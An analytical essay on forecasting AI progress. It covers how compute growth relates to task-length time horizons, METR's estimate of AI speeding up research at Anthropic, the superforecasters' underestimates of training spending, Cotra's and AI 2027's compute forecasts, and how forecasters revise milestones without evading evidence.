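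Whitfill and colleagues used two families of language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, to test the claim that e is constant. The models within each family differ in size but use the same algorithms. On a logarithmic scale, a single slope explained 91% of the variation in time horizon within each combination of family and test, and 95% after they adjusted for models that had too much or too little data for their size. The gains flattened somewhat for the largest models. They estimated most of these time horizons from scores on other tests, and they do not consider the evidence decisive.

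Whitfill and colleagues based their forecast on OpenAI's projections of its spending, in which compute grows at about its old rate until 2028 and then more slowly. In this forecast, AI would first complete month-long tasks with 50% reliability in 2033, instead of 2029 on the old trend. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress toward them remains to be made when the slowdown begins. If growth halves, a milestone that was one year away is delayed by one year, and one that was five years away is delayed by five. Diminishing returns to compute would lengthen these delays. When Whitfill and colleagues allowed for them, the delay for week-long tasks rose from two years to seven.

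### Task length has outpaced compute

METR's latest measurements don't fit that forecast. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the time horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months. That is tenfold growth a year, compared with 3.3-fold for a doubling time of seven months. They also report that public models reach time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

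Whitfill and colleagues found that OpenAI's research compute and time horizon had grown at nearly the same rate. If that relationship still held, a tenfold yearly rise in the time horizon would require roughly a tenfold yearly rise in compute. Compute at both OpenAI and Anthropic has grown more slowly than that. OpenAI's grew about fourfold a year through 2025, which would double the time horizon every six months. Anthropic has quadrupled its spending each year, and with better chips its compute may have grown sixfold a year, which would double the time horizon about every 4.6 months.

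The acceleration brings the forecast forward considerably. At the current rate, public models would reach month-long tasks (about 167 working hours) around September 2027. Even if growth had halved immediately after METR's update, they would reach them by mid-2028, earlier than the 2029 date Whitfill and colleagues projected with no slowdown.

Compute could still be driving progress, however, if labs moved it to its most productive uses, such as reinforcement learning on the kind of task METR can score automatically. These gains end when there is little compute left to move, and the time horizon might then grow in proportion to compute again, from a higher starting point. The new data rule out a fixed ratio between the growth rates of compute and the time horizon, but they don't show that progress would continue through a chip shortage, because there hasn't been one.

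The 3.6-month figure is also much better established for coding than for research in general. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long people need for each task and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%, although the time horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3. But Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, found that time horizons extrapolated from general test scores were, at 80% reliability, 33 times the figure from OpenAI's internal data and 41 times the figure from Google's. OpenAI's internal time horizon also grew far more slowly between June and October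 than the extrapolation implied. If tasks like these set the pace of AI research, the rate of progress may be closer to that of compute growth than METR's main trend suggests.

### Whether research labor can replace compute

Whether AI progress would survive a compute slowdown depends largely on how well extra research labor can make up for missing chips. AI systems now supply some of that labor. METR staff spent eleven weeks examining internal data and interviewing employees for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The central estimate was 1.9 times the earlier pace, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*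 (2026). Including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4.

In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the speed-up, and that METR tentatively credits AI assistance with about 80% of the current acceleration. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) concludes that Anthropic has probably already crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration", which requires that progress be twice as fast as before and that AI, not extra compute, be the plausible cause. Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

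Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes the 80%. Researchers with no compute can't find out which of their ideas work, so a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to buy more compute for experiments. Tadepalli uses a formula from Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ labor^0.55 × research compute^0.45

If AI doubles the effective amount of research labor and the company also doubles its research compute, software progress doubles. Without the extra compute, it would rise only 1.46-fold, so AI labor alone accounts for 46% of the gain. Tadepalli also puts AI's share below half.

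METR and Tadepalli can both be right about compute, because METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, while Tadepalli's argument concerns compute for experiments. They also differ over whether to attribute progress to the AI or to the chips when better AI prompts a company to buy more chips. Tadepalli's attribution is more useful for predicting the effects of a slowdown, because the company could not buy those extra chips in one.

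Estimates of how much labor matters differ widely. In an appendix, Whitfill and colleagues add human researchers to their model and give labor a weight of 0.67, based on data from OpenAI. The table applies that weight, the zero weight from their main model, and Greenblatt's weight to the same two changes.

| Weight on labor | Research speed with ten times the labor, same compute | Research speed with half the compute, same labor |
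|---|---|---|
| 0 (Whitfill and colleagues, main model) | 1× | 0.5× |
| 0.55 (Greenblatt) | 3.5× | 0.73× |
| 0.67 (Whitfill and colleagues, appendix) | 4.7× | 0.8× |

Formulas like Greenblatt's assume that enough labor can make up for any shortage of compute, which is doubtful for large shortages. Some ideas work only at scale, so testing them takes large experiments, however good the researchers are. AIs that do research also run on chips, so a shortage of chips limits the supply of AI labor. But better software can get more labor from the same chips, and good researchers waste fewer experiments.

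Whitfill and colleagues calculate that if human staff grows 1.6-fold a year, as at OpenAI, halving compute growth would slow the growth of the time horizon by about 45% instead of 50%. Available measurements are too imprecise to distinguish the two, since METR's estimate for a single company runs from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how it analyzes the tests. The difference would be larger if AI did much of the research. If AI made the effective research workforce grow tenfold a year, and compute had been growing fourfold before its growth was halved, the same formula gives a slowdown of only about 28%. A forecaster would need at least a year of data from several labs to detect even that difference. It would be much easier to recognize progress speeding up while compute growth slowed.

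### The cost of a six-week delay

On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay pretraining, the initial stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, to January. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate that this would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thought the true delay might be slightly longer.

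Anthropic is also experimenting with a 14-day wait before it uses each new frontier model to improve later ones. Lifland estimates that if the company kept to this throughout takeoff, an AI able to automate all AI research would arrive about two weeks later, and one able to do nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same project's model in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* and found that the 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. In this model, repeatedly waiting two weeks to use better AI researchers causes a longer delay than starting one large training run six weeks late.

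Compute may still matter a lot, even though the estimated effect of the delay is small. Anthropic keeps its chips during the delay and can use them for experiments, so its research compute need not fall. The estimate also comes from a model in which AI labor already speeds up research, an effect that Whitfill and colleagues leave out. It therefore depends on that model being right and can't be used as evidence for it.

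A real slowdown in compute growth may come too late to settle the dispute. Lifland and colleagues find that even if progress only continues at its recent pace, AI will probably be able to take over AI research by the end of 2027. On Epoch AI's figures, training runs would have reached their length limit only a few months earlier, and the leading labs could keep taking over other companies' chips for another year or more.

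## How forecasters revise spending milestones and keep their wider view

A forecast of AI spending depends on many beliefs about technology, investors, regulation and the pace of research. When the forecast fails, the forecaster has to decide which of those beliefs to change. The best record of such a failure comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022 and which closed a month before the release of ChatGPT.

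### The tournament's spending question

The tournament brought together 80 superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests, and 89 experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biosecurity, climate change or existential risk in general. They worked in teams, argued in writing and revised their answers over four months. One question asked how much the compute for the largest AI experiment would cost by the end of 2024, 2030 and 2050.

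In *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, Hadshar reports that the median spending forecast for 2024 was $35 million among superforecasters, from 31 or 32 answers, and $60 million among experts. The typical superforecaster gave only a 5% chance to a figure above $70 million. The experts started much higher than the superforecasters and came down during the discussions, while the superforecasters went up only a little.

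The superforecasters' medians for 2024 and 2050 imply that spending doubles every 8.4 years, or grows about 9% a year. On that path, the largest training run of 2050 would cost about $300 million.

OpenAI had probably passed the 2024 median before the tournament closed. It finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, and even the low estimate for that run, which counts only depreciation and energy, is $40 million. GPT-4.5 came out in February 2025, so most of its training was probably in 2024. It cost about $390 million at rental prices, 11 times the superforecasters' median. Half that amount, to allow for the usual gap between rental prices and depreciation, is still more than five times their median. In July 2025, Grok 4, at $490 million, passed the path's figure for 2050 about 25 years early.

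The teams had reasons for their low numbers, and several of the reasons were true:

- Training costs had stayed near $10 million for some years. One team noted that the older trend called for a run of $0.2–1.5 billion in 2021, whereas GPT-3 had cost only $4.6 million in 2020.
- The same trend, carried forward to 2023 or 2024, led to an impossible $200 billion.
- Meta and Google were cutting costs, and cheaper chips and better algorithms would make up for larger models.
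- Language models were running short of text to train on, so some forecasters expected GPT-4 to be not much larger than its predecessors.
- Experiments longer than a few months seemed unwise, which would limit what anyone could spend on one.

The first two points show that one very steep trend had ended, and many participants then assumed almost no growth. The rate that Cottier and colleagues later measured, 2.4-fold a year, lay between those extremes. Growth at that rate from GPT-3's $4.6 million gives about $240 million by the end of 2024. The point about the length of experiments was sound too, but developers could still spend more by using more chips. Participants who expected higher spending, citing competition between rich companies and the value AI would create, were closer to what happened.

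### What Cotra assumed

Cotra had published her own spending assumptions in 2020, in a report estimating when developers will be able to afford enough compute to train transformative AI. She assumed that the most expensive training run by 2025 would cost $1 billion, with $300 million as a conservative figure. For later years, she based her estimate on what a company could afford. The leading technology companies held $50–100 billion in cash, had market values around ten times as large, and could perhaps borrow against half of their market value. A company might therefore spend hundreds of billions of dollars on a transformative project by 2040. If the whole project cost two to ten times as much as the compute for its final training run, that compute could cost about $100 billion.

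For spending to grow from $1 billion in 2025 to $100 billion in 2040, it must double roughly every two years. Cotra's model used a doubling time of two and a half years, with growth slowing later until spending reached 1% of the largest economy's output.

Her early milestones were too high. She expected a $20 million run by the end of 2020 and an $80 million run by the end of 2021. Her forecast of $1 billion for 2025 was about twice the largest public estimate, though she also expected that outsiders would never hear about the most expensive runs. *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model?*, written before the deadline, judged her a bit too aggressive and the tournament's participants much too conservative. That assessment has held up, as her error was about a third the size of theirs when measured in orders of magnitude.

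Cotra's model set too high a level for 2025, but this did not make it too fast overall. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reports a later analysis that found both Cotra and Davidson had underestimated the yearly growth of effective compute.

In August 2022, Cotra judged a $1 billion training run by 2025 a little less likely than before because technology shares had fallen sharply. In the same update, she moved her median date for transformative AI from 2050 to 2040, so someone who had followed only her spending milestone would have wrongly guessed that her timeline had lengthened.

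The superforecasters' spending numbers were also a poor guide to their wider view. When Hadshar put their median inputs into Cotra's model, its median date moved to about 2090, and slower growth in spending accounted for more of the change than any other input. The model still produced a 35% chance that transformative AI would be affordable by 2070, whereas the superforecasters put the chance that world output would grow more than 15% in some year by then at 3.75%. Most of their skepticism therefore came from something other than those inputs, and correcting their spending forecast need not have changed it much. They also gave such growth only a 3% chance by 2100, which is inconsistent because the chance cannot fall as the period gets longer, so the exact values of their long-range forecasts deserve little weight.

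### Accuracy and long-run beliefs

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* found almost no correlation between participants' short-term accuracy and how much risk they saw in the century ahead, from AI or anything else. The 2025 analysis measured accuracy on the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had answers by then.

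Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall, but both underestimated AI. On four measures of AI progress, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, while experts had given them 24.6%. For a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, the figures were 2.3% and 8.6%. Both groups expected too much progress in climate technology. Individual participants did no better than a simple rule that extended the current trend.

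The lack of correlation concerns catastrophic risk rather than takeoff speed, and is based on questions covering only a few years. Still, it is a reason to be cautious about trusting someone's takeoff forecast because they forecast spending well. The participants most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but ordinary ones for the next few years. Yudkowsky described his own position the same way in 2021.

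People who expect powerful AI soon have also underestimated AI companies' revenue. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes a survey of 421 people, half of whom expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) note in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* that the participants' forecast for the leading AI companies' combined revenue was about half the actual figure, though they overestimated progress on a well-known coding test. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared many groups' forecasts with the following 18 months and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, while only the leaders of AI companies had mostly been too optimistic, and only slightly.

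### AI 2027's compute forecast

The AI Futures Project published a much more detailed compute forecast in April 2025 with its scenario *AI 2027*. In *Compute Forecast*, Dean (2025) expected the world's stock of AI chips to grow 2.25-fold a year, from 10 million H100-equivalents in March 2025 to 100 million by the end of 2027. Better chips would contribute a factor of 1.35 a year and higher production a factor of 1.65. Dean thought advanced packaging and high-speed memory would limit production, because AI chips used only a few percent of TSMC's most advanced manufacturing lines.

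The next table compares the forecast with later estimates.

| Quantity | Dean's forecast | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| World stock, end of 2025 | 18 million H100-equivalents | 12–18 million |
| Growth in world stock during 2025 | 2.1-fold | about threefold |
| OpenAI's compute, end of 2025 | about 1.6 million | 1.74 million (1.25–2.19 million) |
| Spending on AI data centers, 2026 | $600 billion | approaching $1 trillion a year in May |
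| Leading company's annualized revenue, end of 2026 | $50 billion | $81 billion in October |

The later figure for the world stock is calculated from Epoch AI's estimates of the leading labs' compute and their share of the total. The forecast for OpenAI starts from Dean's estimate of 460,000 at the end of 2024 and assumes growth of 3.4-fold a year, his rate for the leading company. The two spending figures may not cover exactly the same costs.

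Dean seems to have overestimated the initial chip stock and underestimated its growth, and the errors partly cancel. If the stock tripled to 12–18 million during 2025, it began the year at 4–6 million, well below his figure of 8.5 million. If chip sales have kept growing 2.5-fold a year, the stock will reach 31–47 million by the end of 2026, a range that includes the 40 million he forecast. So far, the stock has grown more than 2.25-fold a year and is on track to reach the level he forecast.

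Lifland and Kokotajlo also judged compute "mostly on pace" in February 2026, with the possible exception of the largest training run. Their best guess was that nobody had done a substantially larger run than GPT-4.5's, though they stressed how uncertain this was. Epoch AI's figures are consistent with this guess. The midpoints of its ranges for GPT-4.5 give about 214 million H100-hours, compared with 246 million for Grok 4.

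The forecasters graded their own work and found that, across all the scenario's numerical predictions, the world had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace. They raised that figure to 75% in July as more data came in. Compute and revenue kept pace with the predictions, but AI's contribution to research fell behind, partly because the forecasters had lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping at the start. A scenario can therefore predict the inputs correctly and still be wrong about how quickly they produce results.

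### How a milestone moves further than a worldview

New evidence can change a spending forecast a lot but a view of takeoff only slightly, as a small calculation with invented numbers illustrates.

A forecaster gives 80% to fast takeoff and 20% to gradual takeoff. The milestone is a $10 billion training run by some set date, which the forecaster considers 30% likely if takeoff will be fast and 70% likely if it will be gradual. The overall probability is

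0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.38

A developer then completes a $1 billion run surprisingly early. The forecaster had given this a probability of 0.4 on the fast view and 0.7 on the gradual view. By Bayes' rule, the probability of fast takeoff becomes

(0.8 × 0.4) / (0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 0.32 / 0.46 ≈ 0.70

The early run also makes the milestone more likely on both views, since a company that has spent $1 billion is closer to spending $10 billion. Suppose the probabilities rise to 0.6 on the fast view and 0.85 on the gradual one. The new overall probability is

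0.70 × 0.6 + 0.30 × 0.85 ≈ 0.68

The forecaster's probability for the milestone has risen 30 percentage points, while their probability of fast takeoff has fallen only ten. Almost none of the rise came from the change of worldview, because the milestone would still have risen to 65% if the forecaster had left fast takeoff at 80%. The forecaster has mainly learned that companies can pay for large training runs sooner than expected, which is true whichever view of takeoff is right.

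The same numbers also determine what the forecaster should conclude if no early $1 billion run takes place.

| | Probability of fast takeoff | Probability of a $10 billion run |
|---|---|---|
| Before the evidence | 80% | 38% |
| After an early $1 billion run | 70% | 68% |
| If there is no early $1 billion run | 89% | 13% |

Hitting a spending milestone moves a forecaster's confidence in fast takeoff one way, and missing it moves that confidence the other way. A forecaster whose confidence would be the same in either case is not using the milestone as evidence.

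Small changes also add up. If the $10 billion run then happens by the set date, the probability of fast takeoff falls again, to 62%. A forecaster who starts at 80% and sees a series of events, each 1.5 times as likely under gradual takeoff as under fast takeoff even given the earlier ones, should drop below 50% at the fourth. A forecaster can reasonably keep a worldview after one missed milestone but should be less confident in it after four.

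### Christiano's revisions

Christiano raised his probability from 25% to 50% that scaled-up deep learning would transform the world soon, because of rapid growth in revenue and investment. He remained a gradualist, still expecting AI's impact to grow large before the most powerful systems arrive. He changed his view of how the transition would go much less than his view of which technology would matter.

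He raised his probability of a fast takeoff, as defined by the output test, from 30% to 40–50%. He reported the change as a number even though it went against the label he had defended since 2018, which is evidence that he wasn't using the definition to hide a retreat from gradualism. He also kept his probability of sudden jumps from nowhere below 10%, so he still believed such jumps were unlikely.

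### The AI Futures Project's revisions

The AI Futures Project has a longer record of forecasts. Its *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists the dates by which Kokotajlo and Lifland each thought there was a 50% chance of AGI, which they define as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The table adds the three updates that followed in 2026.

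| Date | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median | Evidence they cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 | models of coding progress built for *AI 2027* |
| July 2025 | – | 2033 | corrected errors in those models; signs that AI tools were slowing programmers down |
| August 2025 | end of 2029 | – | discussion with Greenblatt |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 | progress slower than the scenario; early results from a new model |
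| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 | the finished AI Futures Model |
| April 2026 | about 1.5 years earlier | about 1.5 years earlier | faster growth in the length of coding tasks |
| August 2026 | slightly earlier | slightly earlier | AI's speed-up of programmers; revenue |
| November 2026 | 35–65% before 2028 (range across the group) | 35–65% before 2028 (range across the group) | METR's study of Anthropic |

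In January 2026 several newspapers reported that the group had pushed back its forecast from 2027. The group replied that 2027 had been its most likely year, while the new dates were medians. The forecast distribution has a long tail of late dates, so its median falls later than its peak. Comparing the old peak with the new median therefore exaggerated the change. Kokotajlo's median had moved by about two and a half years.

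The group has reversed the direction of its revisions as new evidence came in. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, 2026) attributes the April revision to METR's improved measurements and to results for new models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. These led Kokotajlo to shorten his estimated doubling time for AI's time horizon from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland to shorten his to 4.5. Kokotajlo's median forecast for an automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030.

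Kokotajlo had expected AI to replace a company's programmers only once it could complete three-year tasks 80% of the time. He cut the task length to one year because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him, a reason less like a measurement than his others. If the length of task AI can complete doubles every four months, this alone would bring the date forward by about six months, roughly a third of the change in his median.

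In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added two ways to forecast when the automated coder would arrive, using revenue and how much AI speeds up programmers. Previous forecasts had used task length, but nobody knew what task length would correspond to full automation of coding. All three methods gave Kokotajlo nearly the same date, which made him more confident. The agreement is some evidence for that date, but he had guessed the inputs for each method, and better coding models drive all three trends. The group acknowledged that it might have chosen inputs that suited its existing views, and that Lifland had looked at the results of one simple model before setting his inputs.

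The largest revision came next, prompted by METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news account from 凤凰网, reports that the yearly gain on Anthropic's internal index of test scores rose from about 15 to about 29 points. Lifland and colleagues calculated that progress was 1.7 times as fast as it would have been without AI's contribution. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4%.

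They responded mainly by keeping the model and selecting the simulations that matched the new figure. Those simulations gave a median date of February 2027 for an AI able to replace the best human researchers. The date moved later when the group also required a speed-up of only 1.2 in May, because in most of the simulations that matched November alone, the speed-up rose more steeply than from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months. Simpler extrapolations mostly gave dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028.

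When an event happens that a model gave such a low probability, trust in the model should also fall. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that there was a 20% chance that the model was badly wrong, and that the probability of a speed-up of 1.7 was 40% if it was badly wrong and 4% if it was right. Observing the speed-up raises the chance that the model is badly wrong to 71%. The group looked for causes, including several of the model's inputs, but reached no firm conclusion. Its new dates therefore depend partly on a model that had just failed a test, although the simpler extrapolations reduce that dependence.

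The group kept much of its wider view through these revisions. It still believes that AI far beyond human ability is possible and may come soon, and that nobody can name the year with confidence. Its takeoff forecasts also changed little. Kokotajlo moved his forecast arrival date by years, but his median time from automated coding to superintelligence stayed between 1 and 1.5 years, and Lifland's stayed at about 2 years.

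Compute spending contributed little to the revisions in either direction. Dean's forecast stayed roughly on course while Kokotajlo's median moved from 2028 to the end of 2030 and back. The group changed its dates mostly because of evidence about what the models could do and how much they helped researchers, and to a lesser extent because of revenue. Forecasters who already expect investment to grow rapidly learn little from seeing it happen.

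### Sound revision and evasion

The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected political experts' forecasts for about twenty years. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he described how the experts defended forecasts that failed. Some said the event would still happen and only their timing was off. Others said it had nearly happened, that an outside shock had interfered, or that the conditions for their forecast had never been met. Some argued they had made the right mistake, since the opposite error would have been worse.

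People who forecast AI spending can use all of these defenses. They can say that Grok 4's $490 million nearly reached Cotra's $1 billion, or that the fall in technology shares in 2022 was an outside shock. Someone who expected a cheap, neglected method to produce AGI can say that it has not appeared yet, and someone who warned of AGI in 2027 can say that it was better to be early than late. These defenses may be true, so using one does not show that a forecaster is being evasive. *Improving judgments of existential risk*, a proposal for new kinds of forecasting tournament, observes that long-term debates tend to stall because nobody has a reliable way to weigh such claims against each other.

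Writing down probabilities in advance helps most. In the invented example, the forecaster gave an early $1 billion run a probability of 0.4 on the fast view. Without a record, the forecaster could later claim it had been 0.7, which would make the likelihood ratio 1 and leave fast takeoff at 80%. The forecaster might sincerely believe this, because people tend to remember having expected what happened. Tetlock asked some experts beforehand how likely an outcome was on their own view and on a rival's. When the rival's view did better, they changed their minds by less than their own numbers required, and the experts most attached to a single big idea changed least.

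By this standard the AI Futures Project does well, since it publishes full distributions with dates. Christiano gave many numbers, but few with deadlines. Yudkowsky named two cost thresholds for AGI projects in 2021, $50 billion and $10 trillion. No single project is known to have come near $50 billion, so he can keep his view without contradicting what he said about project costs. His view is more open to challenge on total investment, because his model all but ruled out trillions in spending and revenue, and industry-wide capital expenditure is now approaching $1 trillion a year.

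A forecaster should also be able to name something that could happen before the final outcome and would count against their view. Christiano did this when he said that AI able to replace programmers while investment was still small would be evidence against his view. Byrnes expects language models to assist skilled people without replacing them, so a company that ran its research with no human researchers would count against his. Finding such informative observations takes work. In one project, interviews with 21 AI experts and three superforecasters produced questions for 2030 that were, on average, nine times as informative about extinction risk as popular AI questions on two forecasting sites.

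Forecasters can have good reason to move a threshold once, because they may learn that they set it in the wrong place. Repeated moves are suspicious when they keep protecting the forecaster's view. Christiano's offer to raise the ceiling on fast-takeoff revenue from $10 trillion to $100 trillion does not fit that pattern, because it weakened his own case. Kokotajlo's cut from three years to one supported the earlier dates he was moving toward. He disclosed the cut and gave a reason, but another on similar grounds would deserve more doubt.

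Another check is whether a forecaster's past revisions went mostly in one direction. If forecasters use all their evidence, nobody should be able to predict the direction of their next revision. Lifland's median moved earlier five times in a row between 2021 and April 2025, from 2060 to 2031. If each move had been equally likely to go either way, the chance of five earlier dates in a row would have been 1 in 32. Lifland has named a likely cause, which is that in 2021 he discounted short timelines because he thought people in AI safety were inclined to believe them. He seems to have dropped that discount gradually. Since April 2025, his median has moved in both directions.

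The November forecast also assumes that nobody substantially and deliberately slows AI development, a condition that could become an excuse if the forecast is wrong. Anthropic has since delayed its next training run by at least six weeks, but Lifland estimated the effect of that delay at two to three days. The delay therefore cannot explain the miss if the AI researcher that the group expects in 2027 has not appeared by the middle of 2028.

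People can already disagree about when a training run first passed $100 million, because GPT-4's cost depends on the accounting method. The first public $1 billion run will raise the same problem. To make that run a fair test of the fast and gradual views of takeoff, forecasters would have to agree now whether to count hardware at rental prices or by depreciation, whether to include failed attempts and experiments, and who decides whether the run qualifies if the developer publishes nothing. Each forecaster would then write down how probable such a run is by a given date under each view.
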